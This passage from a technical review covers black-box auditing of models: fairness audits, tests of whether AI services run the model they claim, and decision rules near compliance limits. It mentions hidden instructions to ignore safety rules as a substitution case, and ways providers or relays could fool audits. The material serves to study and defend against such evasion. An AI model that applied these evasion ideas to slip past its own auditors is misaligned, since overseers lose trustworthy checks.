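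Ajarra and colleagues tested the Fourier auditor on COMPAS and on datasets about school performance and drug use. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest on each dataset, used budgets of up to 1,000 queries, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the conference version, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025) report that the auditor's average parity error for logistic regression on COMPAS was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling and 0.312 for the best variant of Yan and Zhang's active method. The Fourier auditor had the lowest error for all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the margin was sometimes small. For logistic regression on the drug data, its error was 0.220, compared with 0.254 for random sampling.

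The main weakness is that the results for random sampling are hard to believe. To measure robustness this way, the auditor randomly alters some of a person's fields and records whether the decision changes. With 1,000 samples, the standard error can't exceed 0.016. Yet in one setting random sampling had an error of 0.333, compared with 0.078 for the Fourier auditor.

A mistake in the robustness formula may be the cause. Ajarra and colleagues calculate the probability that the decision changes using a sum that measures how well the two decisions agree. For a model that approves everyone, the formula gives 1, although altering the fields never changes a decision. The table of parity errors also has identical figures for COMPAS and the school data for two of the three kinds of model, which suggests a copying error. The study is therefore weak evidence that the Fourier method is better than random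 sampling.

The theory doesn't explain the reported advantage either. For parity, the bound is on the order of 1/ε² queries, the same as for random sampling. For robustness, it is on the order of 1/ε, so 1,000 queries should give an error of around 0.001, ignoring constants, but the measured errors were between 0.016 and 0.139. The constant depends on the model's coefficients and may be large. The auditor also introduces error by discarding coefficients below a cut-off, and extra queries don't remove this error unless the auditor also lowers the cut-off.

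### Comparing people from different groups

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* replaces ordinary queries with cross-group queries. The auditor picks one person from each group, and the owner reveals only how the model's decisions about them differ. With two groups, the reply is 1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average reply over randomly chosen pairs is the signed parity gap. A reply of 0 doesn't reveal whether the model approved or refused both people, which makes the model harder to copy.

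The auditor starts with a set of candidate functions, or bias probes, that predict these replies. It asks only about combinations on which the remaining candidates disagree, as a manipulation-proof audit does with candidate models. Direct sampling of k groups takes on the order of k/ε² queries. With bias probes, the number of queries can grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε if the star number is small. The star number is the size of the largest set of queries in which, for each query, some candidate differs from a fixed reference candidate on that query and no other in the set. An auditor may have to check every query in such a set, because no answer can be inferred from the others.

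The experiments used COMPAS, the school data and a German credit dataset, with linear models, random forests and neural networks. Each ran with ten random seeds. The baselines were random sampling, reconstruction of the model, and Yan and Zhang's method where it applied. After 1,000 queries, bias probes generally had a much smaller error than random sampling or reconstruction, but reconstruction had almost no error when it found the true model among its candidates.

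For a linear model on COMPAS, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.00002 with bias probes and 0.00005 with Yan and Zhang's method. Changing the model's decision for one person would usually move the gap by more than that, so both auditors had practically identified the model's behaviour. Random sampling with 1,000 queries typically has an error of 0.02 to 0.03.

The active auditors did far better than the worst case because they used the fact that the model was linear. They would lose this advantage if the class of models were unknown or very flexible. On the school data, the error with bias probes was 0.007.

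The query counts are also not directly comparable. A cross-group query with four groups depends on four decisions, so 1,000 such queries involve 4,000 decisions.

### An audit that can stop early

The Fourier and bias-probe auditors estimate a gap but don't pass or fail the model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether the gap exceeds a limit of 0.05, so one can count the wrong verdicts. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at most 0.05, not that it is zero.

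The auditor queries one person at a time and applies a stopping rule after each decision:

1. Find the two group rates that best fit the data among pairs at most 0.05 apart, and the two that fit best among pairs further apart.
2. Compare how probable the data would be under each pair.
3. Fail the model if the violating pair makes the data at least 16 times as probable as the compliant pair does.
4. Pass the model if the compliant pair makes the data at least 4.75 times as probable.
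5. Otherwise, query another person. If the auditor reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of people, the audit ends without a verdict.

The two ratios come from a classical sequential test with a 5% chance of a false fail and a 20% chance of a false pass. That test compares two fully specified hypotheses, but here each hypothesis covers many possible rates. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore don't claim that those error rates hold here, and instead measure how often each verdict occurs.

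The experiments used two small neural networks for each of the Adult and ACS datasets, one well trained and one deliberately undertrained, with 20 runs per audit. The audits tested for parity between men and women, and for equal opportunity, which compares the two groups' rates of favourable predictions among people who actually earn more than $50,000.

If the groups are the same size and their rates are near one half, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about (Δ−0.05)²/2 per query, where Δ is the true gap. The logarithm has to reach ln 16 to fail a model or ln 4.75 to pass one. The table compares this rough prediction of the query counts with the results for an auditor who sees only decisions.

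| Data and measure | True gap | Predicted queries | Average queries | Correct verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, parity | 0.172 | 375 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Adult, parity | 0.171 | 380 | 215 | 100% | 0% |
| ACS, parity | 0.092 | 3,100 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| ACS, parity | 0.089 | 3,600 | 2,412 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.082 | 5,400 | 2,492 | 30% | 70% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 8,700 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
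| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 3,500 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.009 | 1,800 | 1,257 | 90% | 0% |

Only two of the 160 runs gave a wrong verdict. Both failed the ACS model with an equal-opportunity gap of 0.009.

The measured query counts are lower than predicted for three reasons. Some runs cross a boundary early by chance. The averages also include runs that ended without a verdict, which would have needed more queries to reach one. On the Adult dataset, the models predict high incomes for relatively few people, so the rates vary less from sample to sample than rates near one half would. Otherwise the counts roughly follow the 1/g² law, with the distance between the true gap and the limit in place of g.

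A test with a fixed number of queries and the same nominal error rates would need about 3,450 queries to detect the ACS parity gap of 0.092, by the normal approximation. The sequential audit used about a third fewer on average. It saves more when the violation is large and the auditor doesn't know this in advance. On Adult, for example, an auditor who had planned for 4,000 queries could stop after about 200.

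Pitsiorlas and colleagues also ran a baseline that uses the whole budget and then compares the observed gap with 0.05. It was right in 95% to 100% of runs, but it always gives a verdict, even when the evidence is weak. For equal opportunity on Adult, it also queries all 3,362 high earners in the pool, so it can't be wrong about the gap in that pool.

### What scores and logits add

Some systems reveal a score between 0 and 1 as well as a decision. Others reveal the logit, an unbounded number from which the system calculates the score. For parity on ACS, logits reduced the average number of queries from about 2,400 to 700. Scores reduced it by 8% for one model and hardly at all for the other. On Adult, scores roughly halved the average, and logits reduced it by about 60%.

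The results for equal opportunity were mixed. On ACS, scores reduced the averages for two models from 2,711 to 1,060 and from 1,257 to 550, but audits with logits mostly ended without a verdict on those models. On Adult, neither scores nor logits consistently helped.

These audits also test a different property, because they compare the groups' average scores or logits instead of their rates of favourable decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.45 and half scores 0.65. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and only half of the second. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also had to set a separate tolerance for each scale, since a gap of 0.05 in decisions doesn't correspond to any fixed gap in logits. Some of the apparent saving may come from the choice of tolerances.

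### When the owner may falsify answers

So far the owner has answered honestly. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an owner who falsifies some answers to make the parity gap look smaller. This is easiest if the owner knows which people the audit covers, so their protocol hides the audit set:

1. The auditor and the owner agree on a large candidate set.
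2. The owner records a decision for everyone in the set and makes a cryptographic commitment to the list.
3. The auditor reads the decisions for a secret random subset by private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry it is.

As in the spot-checking audit, the owner can't tailor its answers to the subset, so the gap in the subset is a fair estimate of the gap in the whole list. The auditor learns only the decisions they retrieve. A million yes-or-no decisions fit into 128 KiB, and at that size each retrieval took about a millisecond.

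The protocol doesn't guarantee that the list contains the model's real decisions, because the owner could falsify entries throughout. To detect this, the auditor includes k people whose real decisions they already know, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If a share s of the list is false, and the owner fails to recognise each test case with probability q, the auditor exposes the owner with probability 1 − (1−qs)ᵏ.

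Godinot and colleagues calculated this chance for tree-based models on COMPAS, a credit card dataset and HateDay, a collection of social media posts. They did not run audits against a deceptive owner. They set each limit at half the model's gap and compared the protocol with an audit of the same size in which the owner knows the audit set. The figures below are for 50 test cases.

| Dataset and groups | Exposed if the audit set is known | Exposed if it is hidden |
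|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit cards, gender | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of exposure is low when the owner has little to hide or one group is small, because the owner then needs to give only a small share of false answers. With a hidden audit set, a 95% chance of exposure would take about 330 test cases for the credit card example and 5,200 for HateDay.

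The calculation probably overstates what hiding the audit set achieves. Godinot and colleagues assume that the owner wants at least an 80% chance of passing, and they derive a safety margin sufficient for this. In all seven of their cases the margin is larger than the limit, so they assume that the owner conceals the entire gap instead of half of it, which doubles the share of false answers. A smaller margin would probably be enough. With one, the chance of exposure for race in COMPAS would rise from 68% to about 75% by a normal approximation, not to 90%. A larger candidate set would force the owner to falsify more answers, but it wouldn't make exposure much more likely, because the chance depends on the share of false answers.

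*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* offers a different defence, in which the auditor asks many similar questions and uses the most common reply. This provably works if similar questions nearly always have the same true answer and the owner falsifies few enough replies that most remain correct. In a test on COMPAS with 40% of replies open to falsification, the average error over five runs rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The reconstruction method's error rose from 0 to 0.074. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the guarantee as stated, because the formula behind it requires at least 377 similar questions for each answer at that level of falsification and the experiment used sets of only 256.

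### Models near the threshold

Of these studies, only the sequential one reports verdicts on models near a limit. The Fourier and bias-probe experiments have no limit. In the study of oblivious audits, every gap is twice the limit, but the study reports the chances of exposing a deceptive owner, not error rates for honest audits. Honest audits would be unreliable in some of its cases. For marital status in the credit card data, for example, the gap is 0.9 percentage points and the limit is about 0.45, but the standard error could be as large as 0.9.

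In the sequential study, the two violating models closest to the limit had equal-opportunity gaps of 0.075 and 0.082 on the Adult dataset. The auditor correctly failed them in 20% and 30% of runs, respectively, and gave no verdict in the rest. It never passed either model, but with 20 runs per model, this is consistent with a false-pass rate of up to 14%.

The runs without a verdict ended because the auditor had queried all 3,362 people in the pool. By then the auditor knew the exact gap in the pool, and that gap was above the limit. The stopping rule still gave no verdict because it treats the pool as a sample from an unlimited population. This makes sense if a regulator cares about the wider population, but the experiment defines the true gap as the gap in the pool, so these runs count as failures.

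The correct verdicts were also partly due to luck. For each model, every run that exhausts the pool ends with the same data, which is not strong enough evidence to fail the model. The runs that failed it must have stopped earlier, because their samples happened to give stronger evidence than the whole pool. The reported averages imply that these runs stopped after about 300 queries for one model and 460 for the other.

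A compliant model just below the limit could fail an audit through the same kind of luck, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues didn't audit one. Of the compliant models they audited, the closest to the limit had a gap of 0.020. They also trained a model with a gap of 0.061 but report no audits of it. By the rough formula used for the table, a verdict on that model would take about 43,000 queries, more than ten times their budget.

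## Field tests of whether an AI service runs the model it claims

Researchers in the fairness experiments could check an auditor's answer because they had the model, but a customer who pays a company to run a model usually can't. Many companies sell access to the same published models, such as Meta's Llama. The customer names a model, sends text and gets text back. The company could save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or substituting a smaller one. It could also fine-tune the model (train it further) or add hidden instructions.

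An auditor can check whether a service runs the model it claims by collecting replies from the service and from a trusted copy of that model, then testing whether both sets come from the same distribution. This is closeness testing, but there are so many possible texts that a test for arbitrary distributions would need far too many samples. Auditors therefore reduce each reply to something simpler before comparing the two sets, though any such simplification hides some differences between the distributions.

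### Comparing replies position by position

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where their characters or tokens match. They average this similarity over pairs of replies from the service, over pairs from the trusted copy, and over pairs with one reply from each. The test statistic is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, which is close to zero if the service and the trusted copy have the same distribution of replies. The auditor estimates how large the statistic can be by chance by repeatedly drawing two sets of replies from the trusted copy and comparing them in the same way.

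A collision test counts identical replies, but small samples of long replies contain hardly any. Comparing replies character by character avoids this problem, but the result depends only on how often each character appears at each position. If one model answers "at" or "in" with equal probability, and another answers "an" or "it" with equal probability, the test can't distinguish them, even though they never give the same answer.

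Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, it detected the altered versions in a median of 77.4% of trials. The rate varied greatly between models. The test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B in 79% of trials, but an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in only 8%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 endpoints across nine providers, where an endpoint is one Llama model at one provider. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning their outputs differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

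A failed test doesn't reveal the cause of the difference, and a pass doesn't show that the provider left the model unaltered. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect outputs, in its case quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to three unofficial resellers. At one, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the official models' outputs on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller serves the model it claims, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected.

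### Reducing a reply to a score

A provider might notice an auditor who sends the same prompt many times, and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once:

1. The auditor sends the service 100 prompts taken from real conversations.
2. The auditor generates 100 replies to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
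3. For each token in a reply, the auditor finds its rank among the trusted model's candidates for that place. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a low score means a predictable reply.
4. The auditor finds the percentile of the service's reply among the 100 trusted scores for the same prompt.

If the two models are the same, the 100 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test checks for departures from this pattern.

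The score measures predictability, so two models can pass as equal if their replies differ in content but are equally predictable. The test also pools the percentiles from all prompts, so high values on some prompts can cancel out low values on others. Because the auditor has to run the model locally, the method works only for models with published weights.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over these shares. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of the model, the average was 64% for Llama 3.2 3B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma 2 9B. For 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, it was about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%.

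On live services, the test found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B at both providers that offered it, Nebius and Novita. Gao and colleagues' test gave the same verdicts.

Another test, described in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), uses a second model to convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the similarities among the original replies with the similarities between original and new replies. Harmless rewording, which the position-by-position test would count as a difference, doesn't affect the result. But the test may also miss a small change with serious consequences, such as a recommended dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg. Rauba and colleagues say that a pass means only that the chosen similarity score showed no shift.

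### One-word answers

Language models are poor at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these biases to identify models. The test has ten questions in each of four languages, asking for random or favourite numbers, colours, animals and so on. It compares the distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

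Bruckner tested 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and accepted the same share of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 answers, the error rate was 10.6%. In every false claim, the model was a different one from the model claimed. Quantized copies of the claimed model would probably be harder to detect.

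The survey also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was unexpectedly close to an openly available Qwen model. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as the median distance of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a similar test for relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The test sends the relay five questions, each with a fixed set of options, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often each option was chosen with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source, and a formula combines the five p-values into one. An audit costs less than five cents.

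Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For each of the four claimed models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct on average. But only one in 16 of the cases in each average was an honest service, so wrongly failing honest services 5% of the time would have lowered the average by only 0.3 percentage points. They also ran these audits on models whose identity they knew, not on live relays.

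One-word answers to trivial questions provide no direct evidence about long replies, so these tests would miss a change that affects only long replies. They also don't cover what a model writes after extended reasoning. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be turned off, and Miao and colleagues turned it off or set it as low as possible.

A relay could also recognise five fixed questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, but didn't test whether the answers keep the same pattern.

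### Comparing a service with its own past

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can still check whether a service has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look only at the first token of each reply. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token. For most prompts this token never varies, and a small change to the model does not change it.

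Chauvin and colleagues therefore search for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token. The service alternates between the tied tokens, but a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time. Ties are common in practice because numerical precision is limited and runs vary, although in theory exact ties should almost never occur. A search with short prompts found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

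The simplest rule would report a change if any token appeared in only one of the two samples. With very few replies, this rule causes many false alarms. If two tokens are tied, three replies are identical a quarter of the time. With three replies to each of five such prompts, the rule would report a change 76% of the time even if the model were unchanged.

In their field test, Chauvin and colleagues measured the total variation distance between an endpoint's new and original replies to each prompt, then averaged it over the prompts. They reported a change if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. One can be confirmed in Together AI's public log: the company replaced Mistral 7B with a different model that had twice as many parameters. Hourly monitoring would have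 cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

Border inputs exaggerate small changes, so the method can detect them even with a seemingly generous cut-off of 0.5. In laboratory tests, it could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which users might never notice. However, it would never raise an alarm about a service that ran the wrong model from the start.

### Exact equality as a null hypothesis

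Apart from Bruckner's, all these tests start from the hypothesis that the two distributions, or the two models, are exactly equal. This makes the rate of false alarms easy to define, but an honest provider may not satisfy it. The studies contain several examples of differences that many customers would consider harmless:

- *Precision.* Providers commonly run Llama with 16-bit numbers instead of the full 32. Gao and colleagues' own test rarely detected the difference, but other tests that they tried detected it reliably with enough samples.
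- *Formatting.* One service left out the space at the start of every reply. The position-by-position test rejected it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.
- *Settings.* Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions or settings. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly.

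Hardware may also affect the results. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, and their test rejected equality in 6% to 9% of trials, against a nominal 5%. The excess is small and could come from the test itself.

The sample size determines whether such differences cause a failure. Suppose rounding changes the probability of one answer from 49.5% to 50.5%. An audit with 50 replies will almost never detect this, but by the normal approximation used earlier, one with 27,100 replies will detect it 95% of the time. The sample size therefore acts as an unstated tolerance, and an auditor with a bigger budget applies a stricter standard without anyone choosing it.

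Some of the studies add an explicit tolerance, as the table shows.

| Study | Requests per test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 | Accepts 32-bit or 16-bit weights, and fails an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests reject it |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Reports a deviation only if more than half of repeated tests reject equality |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Up to 15 a day | Accepts an average distance below 0.5 on border inputs |
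| Bruckner | About 120 to 600 | Accepts a divergence below a cut-off based on known models |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | None |

The rules based on repeated tests still depend on the sample size, because a service passes if a test of that size would miss its deviation at least half the time. Listing acceptable versions, as Gao and colleagues do, is clearer and protects an honest provider that runs either version. But an auditor can't list every harmless combination of hardware and software.

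Bruckner's method is the closest of these to a tolerant test, but its cut-off depends on what counts as the same model. Bruckner calibrated the cut-off by splitting each model's answers into two halves, both from the same mix of providers. The median divergence was 0.140 between these halves, 0.227 between two providers serving the same model, and 0.463 between different models. Honest providers may therefore fail a test whose cut-off is based on the split halves.

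Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model and flagged ten as anomalies because their answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner notes that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain such results. Secret substitution seems an unlikely explanation even for the distance of 0.392 between GPT-4's answers through OpenAI and through Microsoft's Azure.

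A better approach would be to measure the distances to versions customers accept and versions they don't, then use those distances to set the inner and outer thresholds. Gao and colleagues' statistic estimates a distance, so it could support such a test. But the distance is only a rough guide to quality. On programming tasks, it accounted for 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions.

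The share of requests that a relay sends to a substitute would be easier to interpret. For example, a contract might allow a cheaper model to handle up to 10% of requests at busy times. Miao and colleagues estimate this share by finding the mixture of two known models that best fits the relay's answers. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. The method assumes that the relay treats audit questions like any other request.

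### Two testers from the theory

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) adapts a tolerant tester from *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*. The resulting tool, Anubis, decides whether a particular model wrote most of the computer programs in a set. The auditor chooses two percentages. Anubis should accept if the model wrote at least the higher percentage of the set, and reject if it wrote at most the lower one. The range between the two percentages is the promise gap.

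Anubis sorts the programs into buckets by the probability the model assigns to each, so that probabilities in the same bucket differ by at most a factor of two. It then compares the share of programs in each bucket with the share in a fresh sample from the model. Within each bucket, it also compares how often individual programs repeat, using a statistic much like the Z described earlier. If another source fills the buckets in the same proportions and few programs repeat, Anubis can't distinguish it from the model. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many services don't reveal.

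In tests on 164 programming tasks, with about 2,000 programs for each, Anubis scored a random set from the upper group above a random set from the lower group more than 90% of the time when the thresholds for the share of programs the model wrote were at least 70 percentage points apart. This measures how well the scores separate the groups, not how often a fixed cut-off gives the right verdict. With thresholds of 20% and 90%, a set in which the model wrote half the programs falls well inside the gap between them. The theorem behind the tester doesn't guarantee these results, because the sample size it requires grows with the number of possible texts.

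Each percentage can also correspond to a range of distances between distributions. If 90% of a set comes from the model, the set's distribution is within 0.2 of the model's in ℓ1 distance. If only 20% does, the distance may be large, or close to zero if the other source produces almost identical programs.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose comparing a language model with a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton is a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to every string. If these numbers are probabilities, the automaton describes a distribution that an auditor can analyse mathematically. The auditor would then test whether the language model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution.

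Their definition requires the tester to accept if the ℓ1 distance is below ε and reject if it is above ε. This leaves no promise gap, so the two-point method shows that no test with a fixed number of samples can satisfy it.

The algorithm itself does have a gap. It picks a length that the automaton's strings rarely exceed, and rejects if more than ε/3 of the language model's outputs are longer. Otherwise, it runs a tolerant test on the shorter strings, with thresholds of ε/3 and ε. The proof relies on an invalid inference that if the total distance is below ε, the distance on the shorter strings must be below ε/3. Suppose ε is 0.3, neither distribution contains long strings, and the distance between them is 0.2. The definition requires the tester to accept, but 0.2 is between the tolerant test's thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, so the test may reject.

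The proof has a similar error in the other direction. If the total distance is 0.35 and long strings account for 0.15 of it, the distance on the shorter strings is again 0.2, and the tester may accept when it should reject. With ε at 0.3, the algorithm is guaranteed to accept only at distances up to about 0.1, provided long strings are rare enough, and to reject only at distances of about 0.5 or more.

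Agarwal and colleagues haven't run the method on a real language model. The number of samples it needs is nearly proportional to the number of possible strings. For replies of at most three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about four trillion samples, ignoring constant factors.

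## Rules for deciding on systems near the boundary

A tester may give either answer about a system inside the promise gap, but a regulator still has to decide whether that system may operate. Suppose the limit on a chatbot's rate of harmful replies is 2%, and an auditor finds 24 harmful replies in 1,500 queries, or 1.6%. With this many queries, an auditor would find 24 or more only 5% of the time if the true rate were 1.1%, and 24 or fewer only 5% of the time if it were 2.2%. The result is reasonably consistent with every rate in between, so it proves neither compliance nor violation.

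More queries may show which side of the boundary a system is on. If the true rate is 1.6%, an audit needs about 12,000 queries for a 95% chance of showing that the rate is below 2%. At 1.9% it needs about 207,000, and at 1.99% about 21 million. Auditors who can't run that many queries need a rule for systems that remain undecided.

### Comparing the result with the limit

The simplest rule passes a system if its observed failure rate is at or below the limit, which here means 30 or fewer failures. The chatbot in the example passes. But a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 2%, which is compliant, passes only about 55% of the time. Larger samples bring that chance closer to 50%, and with 150,000 queries it is 50.5%.

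Jiang and Yang prove a similar result for manufacturing in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026). Factories often approve a process if its capability index is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. Engineers usually estimate it from 20 to 50 parts. Under mild conditions, if the true index equals the threshold, the chance of approval tends to one half as the sample grows. By Jiang and Yang's formula, a process with a true index of 1.5 fails about one time in five when engineers measure 30 parts.

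A larger sample reduces the number of systems with unpredictable verdicts, because the unstable band around the threshold narrows in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,500 queries, the verdict is less than 95% predictable for a chatbot whose true rate is between about 1.5% and 2.7%. With 150,000 queries, that band narrows to between about 1.94% and 2.06%.

### Who has to prove what

An auditor can instead presume one answer and require evidence for the other. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the system passes unless there is enough evidence of a violation, and under the opposite presumption it fails unless there is enough evidence of compliance. The table shows both rules for 1,500 queries and a 5% chance of error at the limit.

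| Rule | Failures allowed | True rates that pass at least 95% of the time | True rates that fail at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner must prove compliance | 20 | 0.94% or less | 1.9% or more |
| Observed rate must be within the limit | 30 | 1.5% or less | 2.7% or more |
| Auditor must prove a violation | 39 | 2.0% or less | 3.4% or more |

With 24 failures, the chatbot fails under the first rule and passes under the other two. The burden of proof hardly narrows the promise gap, but it determines whether the gap lies below or above the limit. The first rule protects the public but harms compliant owners, since a chatbot with a true rate of 1.6% fails 76% of the time. The third protects owners, but a chatbot with a true rate of 2.4% passes 73% of the time.

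The presumption also affects how much evidence an owner will want to provide. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, the owner has no incentive to disclose anything. If the owner allows only 100 queries, the auditor needs at least six failures to prove a violation, and a chatbot with a 4% failure rate, twice the limit, passes 79% of the time. With 1,500 queries, it would pass about 0.2% of the time. If the owner has to prove compliance, a small sample hurts the owner, because even a perfect record isn't enough with fewer than 149 queries.

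A statistical test can reject its null hypothesis but can't confirm it. Cen and Alur raise this problem with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They read the law as requiring a "statistically significant" audit, but it doesn't state the null hypothesis. If the null is compliance, an employer with a fair tool could keep supplying data indefinitely and probably never reach significance.

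### Guard bands

Engineers who measure physical objects have had the same difficulty for much longer. An international guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) uses the terms "simple acceptance" and "shared risk" for the rule that compares a measurement directly with the limit. When a measurement falls very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, whether the inspector accepts or rejects the item. The guide's remedy is a guard band, which is a gap between the limit on the true value and the limit the inspector applies to the measurement.

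Guarded rejection sets the limit for measured values outside the permitted limit, to avoid penalising someone who complied. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more. Guarded acceptance sets the limit for measured values inside the permitted limit, to avoid passing something that violates the standard. Each rule reduces one of these risks and increases the other.

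*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, lists common widths for guard bands. If errors are normally distributed, a band of two standard uncertainties keeps the risk of a false pass below 2.5%, and a band of three keeps it below 0.16%. For the chatbot, two standard uncertainties at the limit are about 0.72 percentage points, so guarded acceptance would allow 19 failures. The table's cut-off of 20 also creates a guard band, about 0.67 points wide. ASME's *Guidelines for Decision Rules* (2002), an American engineering standard, calls the choice of rule "ultimately a business decision".

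These widths cover only the uncertainty that the inspector has measured. An AI audit may also have a biased grader or unrepresentative prompts, and the owner may retrain the model. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) deals with variation between training runs in models that use a phone's magnetic sensor to locate a person in a mine. The researchers train the same configuration many times and base the decision to deploy it on the 5% quantile, the performance that 95% of the runs exceed. One configuration easily passed a test based on its average, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. A guard band based only on the number of test queries would not have covered this risk.

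### Leaving the verdict open

Nothing forces the auditor to choose between two verdicts. ILAC describes a scheme with four:

- *Pass*, if the result is below the limit by more than the guard band.
- *Conditional pass*, if it is below the limit but inside the band.
- *Conditional fail*, if it is above the limit but inside a matching band on the other side.
- *Fail*, if it is beyond that second band.

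With bands of two standard uncertainties, the chatbot gets a conditional pass. Readers of the report can then see that the result was close, which a plain pass would not show. But a regulator still has to decide whether the chatbot may operate in the meantime. An "undetermined" verdict works like a fail if the regulator forbids it. If the regulator allows it, the verdict works like a pass for as long as it lasts, and the owner has little reason to hurry.

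The auditor can also keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough, as in the sequential fairness audits of Pitsiorlas and colleagues. Abraham Wald published the original form of this test in 1945. In his version, the auditor chooses two rates, such as 1.6% and 2%, and accepts either verdict for rates between them. Wald called this range the indifference zone, and it serves as a promise gap. For error probabilities of about 5%, the audit stops when the data are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other.

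After 24 failures in 1,500 queries, the data are only 1.9 times as probable at 1.6% as at 2%, so the audit continues. Wald's approximations give the average length of such an audit:

| True rate | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 |
| 1.6% | 6,100 |
| 1.8% | 9,500 |
| 2% | 5,600 |
| 4% | 590 |

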